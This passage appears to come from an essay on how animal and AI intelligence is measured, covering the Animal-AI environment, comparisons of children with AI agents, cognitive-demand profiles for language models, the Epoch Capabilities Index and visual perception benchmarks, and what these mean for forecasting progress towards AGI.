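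Good experiments therefore have to meet strict conditions, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) lists three. The subject must already have the basic functions the task depends on, such as moving about, recognising shapes and wanting the reward. Success must require the ability under study. The experimenter must remove or control for anything else that could produce success, such as the smell of food in a maze.

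### The Animal-AI environment

Benjamin Beyret, Hernández-Orallo, Cheke, Halina, Shanahan and Crosby built an environment to try to apply these conditions to machines. Shevlin co-wrote *The limits of machine intelligence*, which made the case for the resulting competition, but others built and ran it.

It is a simulated arena, 40 units square, with realistic physics. The agent is a sphere one unit wide that can move forwards and backwards and turn left or right. It sees through a single camera and senses its own speed. Green and yellow spheres serve as food, while red spheres and red patches of floor end the trial with a penalty. The experimenter can add walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and simple tools, or turn off the lights. The agent also loses a small amount of reward at each step, so it scores higher if it finishes quickly.

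The agent's body is deliberately simple, which removes some of the confusion that complicated limbs cause but also rules out tasks that require grasping. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes a later, similar environment for an agent with limbs.

The test battery had 300 tasks in ten categories:

- getting food in the open
- choosing the better reward
- getting round obstacles
- avoiding penalties
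- spatial reasoning
- coping with superficial changes, such as different colours
- navigating when the lights go out
- remembering objects that have gone out of sight
- comparing quantities
- causal reasoning, including the use of tools

By the designers' account, nematodes could solve some of the easier tasks, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees had solved the hardest.

Competitors in the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics received the arena and all the objects but none of the tests, and could train their agents however they liked. Withholding the tests is unusual in AI, where developers often test a system on problems very similar to the ones it trained on. It is closer to how psychologists test animals, because practice on similar mazes would spoil a test of navigation.

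Beyret and colleagues illustrated the difference with two agents that used the same learning algorithm. One trained on mazes with a two-by-two layout. The other never saw a maze, but practised in arenas with more and more randomly placed walls. They then tried both agents on four kinds of maze, with these success rates:

| Training | Two-by-two | Three-by-three | Scrambled | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
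| Two-by-two mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Random walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

The first agent got steadily worse as the mazes became less like its training. Beyret and colleagues emphasised that the second agent's performance fell much less. But the first agent still did better on every maze, by 35 percentage points on the two-by-two layout and by only 2 on the scrambled and circular ones. Varied training therefore made performance more even, but did not improve it on any maze.

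### Results for AI agents and children

Halfway through the competition, the best entries scored around 40%. They did best on navigation and on choosing between rewards, and worst on tasks that required planning or keeping track of hidden objects. The designers estimated human performance at close to 100%, but nobody had yet tested this properly.

Voudouris and colleagues therefore gave 40 of the tasks, four from each category, to children aged 6 to 10 as an online game. They compared 52 children with 30 of the 61 AI agents from the competition. Most of the agents they left out had failed two of the four simplest tasks, so the comparison favours the AIs. The children watched a two-minute video, had some practice rounds, and were given twice as long for each task to allow for slower reactions.

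On average, the children earned 0.61 of the available points and the AIs 0.34. The two groups did not differ significantly in getting food or choosing between rewards, but the children did significantly better in the other eight categories. At least six children solved every task. The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, were each at the 22nd percentile of the children overall.

Trrrrr, which won the competition, did well on one task with a Y-shaped barrier and very badly on another in which the agent and the food had swapped places. Changing the colour of the walls and floor also significantly affected the AIs' scores on a simple navigation task. An agent that understood how to get round a barrier should cope with such changes, so Voudouris and colleagues suspected that the agents were using shortcuts.

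The two leading agents also had different cognitive profiles, despite nearly identical total scores. Compared with the children, ironbar was at the 97th percentile for getting food and the 1st for coping with superficial changes, while Trrrrr was at the 46th and 18th.

The children did badly on the tool-use tasks, although children can solve many of the real-life versions. Older children did not do clearly better than younger ones, but those who often played games with a joystick tended to cluster together, so the test probably measured video-game skill in part. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the hardest last, so tiredness may have contributed to the children's lower scores at the end.

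Success also needs careful interpretation. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in a later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, compared several agents on a foraging task with ten pieces of food. After a million steps of practice, Dreamer-v3, an advanced learning system with 200 million adjustable parameters, did no better, statistically, than a hand-written program that simply steered towards food and changed direction when it got stuck. The program could perceive the arena more easily, since its sensors identified objects directly while Dreamer-v3 had to learn from images. Even so, a high foraging score clearly doesn't show what kind of process produced it.

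In another task from the same paper, the agent had to press a button to release food. The hand-written program failed because of poor perception. It could find the button, but its sensors could not detect which side to press.

### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested whether models that could answer written questions about the physical world could also act in one. Each model received an image of the arena and replied with written commands to think, turn a given number of degrees or move a given number of steps. It attempted each task three times, which gave 12 trials per category.

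The models completed some of the tasks in the two easiest categories but only occasionally succeeded at harder ones. They never did better than the ten best competition entries, and the children did much better than the models overall. In a second experiment on the first three categories, the researchers added a worked example to the instructions, but it made no notable difference overall. GPT-4o improved in two categories and Gemini got worse in two. With 12 trials per category, one extra success raises a score by about eight percentage points, so these changes are weak evidence that the example had an effect.

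The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores may also be a poor measure of what the 2024 models understood. A model got a new image only after it had finished a movement, so it could turn right round and miss food it had passed on the way. It was limited to 30 sets of commands per task. Unlike the children, the models could not carry over what they learned from one task to the next.

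Mecattaf and colleagues also noticed that the models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then just missed it. They attributed this to the coarse controls. Their instructions probably contributed too, because they told the models not to turn by less than 25 degrees. If the food is 20 units away and 10 degrees to one side, an agent one unit wide that goes straight ahead will pass about 3.5 units from it.

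The experiment shows that these models performed worse than children under these conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that they lacked physical common sense. Mecattaf and colleagues concluded only that the models "may lack" the physical reasoning abilities of humans. They planned to train models on simple navigation first, so that difficulty with the controls would no longer obscure the reasoning they wanted to test.

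## What this means for evaluating and forecasting AI

Benchmark scores are as hard to interpret as scores in the Animal-AI arena. Someone deciding whether to use an AI system for a new job usually has only its benchmark results to go on, and these extrapolate poorly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Nobody can predict from that score which problems the model will solve, even when one is obviously easy and another obviously hard. It is also a poor guide to performance on other mathematics tests.

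The programme's practical proposal is to measure the abilities that explain a system's successes and failures, and to use those measurements to predict how it will perform on tasks it has not yet tried. Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and Burden but not Shevlin, made the most thorough attempt at this.

Shevlin's own contribution to benchmarking was co-authoring BIG-bench, which belongs to an older approach. Zhou and colleagues accept that pooling many tasks, as BIG-bench does, can cover a wider range of difficulty. But averaging the results makes it unclear which abilities the score reflects.

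### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues examined the questions before looking at any model's answers. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand that a question can make, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover knowledge of different fields.

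The other two measure features that make a question harder without requiring any particular ability. One is how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. The other is how long a competent person would need to complete it. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but don't require more skill at arithmetic. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

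GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

The ratings suggest that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several benchmarks for reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish a fairly good system from a very good one.

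A rating is still a judgement about what a question requires, and it can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a classic false-belief story might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning, but ToMnet's success had already cast doubt on whether such tasks require theory of mind. The scale for unusual questions helps with memorised answers, but not with mistakes about which abilities a question requires.

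### Fitting a profile

To measure one ability, the researchers take only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They work out how often the model succeeds at each level and fit a curve:

*p*(*l*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*l* − *a*)))

Here *p*(*l*) is the chance of success at level *l*, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's ability. The chance of success is one half when *l* equals *a*, so a model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level 4 questions right, and more of the easier ones. Estimating the model's ability on all 18 scales produces its cognitive profile.

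Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone padded the test with hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level of difficulty, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other models did, whereas factor analysis can give a different answer whenever new models are added to the sample.

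The profiles of 15 language models, the most recent from around the start of 2025, showed patterns that a total score would have hidden. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step were clearly better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at questions about other minds, although there were only about 300 such questions.

The abilities are not fully separate, however. A question rated 4 for both logic and natural science counts towards both curves, so a model that fails it because of poor logic will also appear weaker in natural science.

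### Predicting success on new questions

A profile allows simple predictions. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with a separate classifier for each language model rather than with the profiles. They trained each classifier on the demand ratings of many questions and the model's record of right and wrong answers. Given the 19 demand ratings for a new question, the classifier estimates the model's chance of success.

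They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. This is easy to confuse with the percentage of correct predictions. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

The classifiers averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of their training and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. A rival method, which trained a language model to predict success from the text of the question, matched them on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. It also took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while a classifier took four seconds on a laptop once the ratings existed.

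The estimated probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points even on new benchmarks. Someone who knows that a system has a 60% chance of success can use that estimate to decide whether to check its work.

These results are good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard. They support the profiles less directly, because a classifier can use any regularity in the numbers, including question length. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set, so a detailed profile may be more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

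Predictions for new benchmarks got worse mainly for models that reason step by step, where AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions. Leading models are now far more capable than those in the study, so testing how well the method works on them will require harder questions. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, describes a way to use the ratings to choose small sets of test questions and so make evaluation cheaper.

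### The case for a single number

The evidence for a single number is better for language models than for animals. David Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. But in the same year Ryan Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, found three factors in a sample of 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

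Samples like these should show strong correlations, because they mix weak models with strong ones. If someone gave a set of tests to children aged 5 to 16, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at nearly everything. The factor is well suited to tracking overall progress, but it is little help in predicting how two models with the same total score will differ.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a composite index that takes advantage of these correlations. Epoch AI, a research group, gives each model one capability number, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *α*. The predicted score is

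1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

and Epoch AI chooses all the numbers together so that the predictions fit the known scores as closely as possible. Two models can therefore have comparable numbers even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the benchmarks they did take. The curve has the same shape as the one that Zhou and colleagues used. The difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from how models perform, and assumes that one kind of capability is enough.

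The index has risen quite steadily. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later, in *The Epoch Brief*, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169.

It also seems to track some kinds of paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

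A rough calculation shows how the two indices might fit together, assuming success on the projects follows the same kind of curve. If five points on Epoch AI's index raise success from 21% to 41.3%, going from 2.5% to 41.3% should take about 17 points. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by about 15 in the 13 months between the two reports. The two figures are close, but the calculation uses very few numbers and was made after the fact. Nobody could have known in 2025 where freelance work sat on the curve, so a forecast of the index could not have been used to forecast success on the projects.

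A single overall score therefore works best for forecasting when the new task requires much the same mix of abilities as the benchmarks used to calculate the score, and when some results already show how hard the task is. A profile of separate abilities is more useful for choosing between models with similar overall scores, or when a task depends heavily on an ability that most benchmarks don't test.

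### Visual perception as a test case

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the average for those five models fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistently correct answers across the variants and repeated attempts.

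Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. A user who knew only that a model was excellent overall would not have expected it to miscount mugs.

The 73% is a share of the errors, not the rate at which models misjudge pictures. It also depends on which questions the researchers chose. They took their categories from failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a more even split on different visual tasks. Of 8,573 failures, 53% came from perception and 41% from inferring something the picture did not show directly, such as what a person intends.

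"Visual perception" is itself too broad to be a single entry in a profile. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them, but the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max did so in five and was better at judging colour, among other things. Counting was difficult for every model, with a best score of 27.5%.

Models can also be better than people at some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and models answered questions about where objects would be after something in a scene had moved. On questions about relations, such as which object was closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people were right 87.2% of the time. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, such as how many objects were near another, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different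 subsets of the questions. Even so, giving these models one low score for vision would be misleading.

Anyone who builds profiles faces the problem of how finely to divide an ability. A profile also can't reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test for. The first version of the scales by Zhou and colleagues covered only text, so it could not have detected the weakness in counting objects in pictures.

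### Profiles as a measure of progress towards AGI

Google DeepMind adopted a similar approach in March 2026, two months before Shevlin joined the company. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed assessing AI systems in relation to human cognitive abilities, drawing on psychology and neuroscience. Shane Legg co-wrote the paper, although the definition of intelligence he had earlier developed with Hutter measured it with a single number. The framework did not come with a finished set of tests. In a blog post also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build them.

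Human abilities are a sensible standard here because AGI is defined by what humans can do. They would be a worse standard for the atlas of intelligence, whose purpose was to stop putting humans at the centre.

An evaluation can also report both a profile and a total. *A Definition of AGI* divides general intelligence into ten domains, based on a widely used theory of human abilities, and compares AI with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. These totals make the speed of progress easy to see, but a system could score 57% by being mediocre at everything or by being excellent at some things and hopeless at others. The profile shows that the models were closer to the second case, since they were good in domains that depend on knowledge and very poor at storing long-term memories.

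### The expectations of 2019

In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin and colleagues held that even the most ingenious AI systems fell dramatically short of the general intelligence found in many animals, but they saw no reason in principle why AGI should be impossible. They wrote that if something like association underlies all thought, bigger networks with more computing power might be enough to achieve it, but that it was too early to tell. They expected the next decade to be crucial in settling whether AGI would require major new ideas.

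The claim about animals was reasonable in 2019, when a program that had mastered Go could do nothing else. Shevlin and colleagues suggested comparing systems by how well they transfer what they learn, retain it, and correct their own errors, and judged that AI came nowhere near animals on any of the three. That is no longer true of transfer, at least in language and mathematics. They also noted that programs that did well at translation, or at working out what a pronoun refers to, used methods that didn't help with other problems, whereas a single language model now does both tasks and many others.

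Retention has improved more slowly, if GPT-5's memory results are a guide. Tests of mathematics or freelance work can't settle how AI compares with animals, because animals can't attempt either. The Animal-AI tasks are a fairer test, but the language models that did badly on them date from 2024.

In 2019, Shevlin and colleagues were open to the idea that scale could take networks a long way without a new theory of intelligence, though it would have been easy to dismiss. That openness now looks like good judgement. Kelly and colleagues list several recent achievements of AI, including a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

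However, these results came from training models to reason at length before they answer, as well as from making them larger. The 2019 paper contrasted "tweaking existing models" and adding computing power with bold new paradigms drawn from neuroscience. Training a model to reason seems closer to the first, though someone could fairly call it a new idea.

AGI is a different matter, because Fable 5.2 still fell short of a professional on more than half of the freelance projects. At the recent rate of improvement, that share could fall a great deal before the decade ends in 2029.

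Shevlin and colleagues also suggested that the first "artificial" general intelligence might include people, with machines extending their memory, attention and understanding of others. They thought this might be achievable sooner than autonomous AGI. People now use AI in much this way, but autonomous systems have also advanced faster than that prediction suggests.

### Shevlin's recent views on AGI

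Shevlin's recent public comments on AGI are mostly in podcasts, and they contain little forecasting. He and the philosopher Dan Williams recorded an episode called "How Close is 'AGI'?" for Williams's podcast, Conspicuous Cognition. The published summary lists definitions, measurement, scepticism and economic effects among the topics, but gives no date or probability from Shevlin.

Shevlin has been more definite about what AI systems are already like. In Wisdom of Crowds' *Just How Worried Should We Be About AI?*, he said that AI has a kind of agency, though not yet the full kind that some sceptics want to see. He and Halina had advised researchers to use rich psychological terms such as "agency" with care, and he qualified the word here much as they had recommended.
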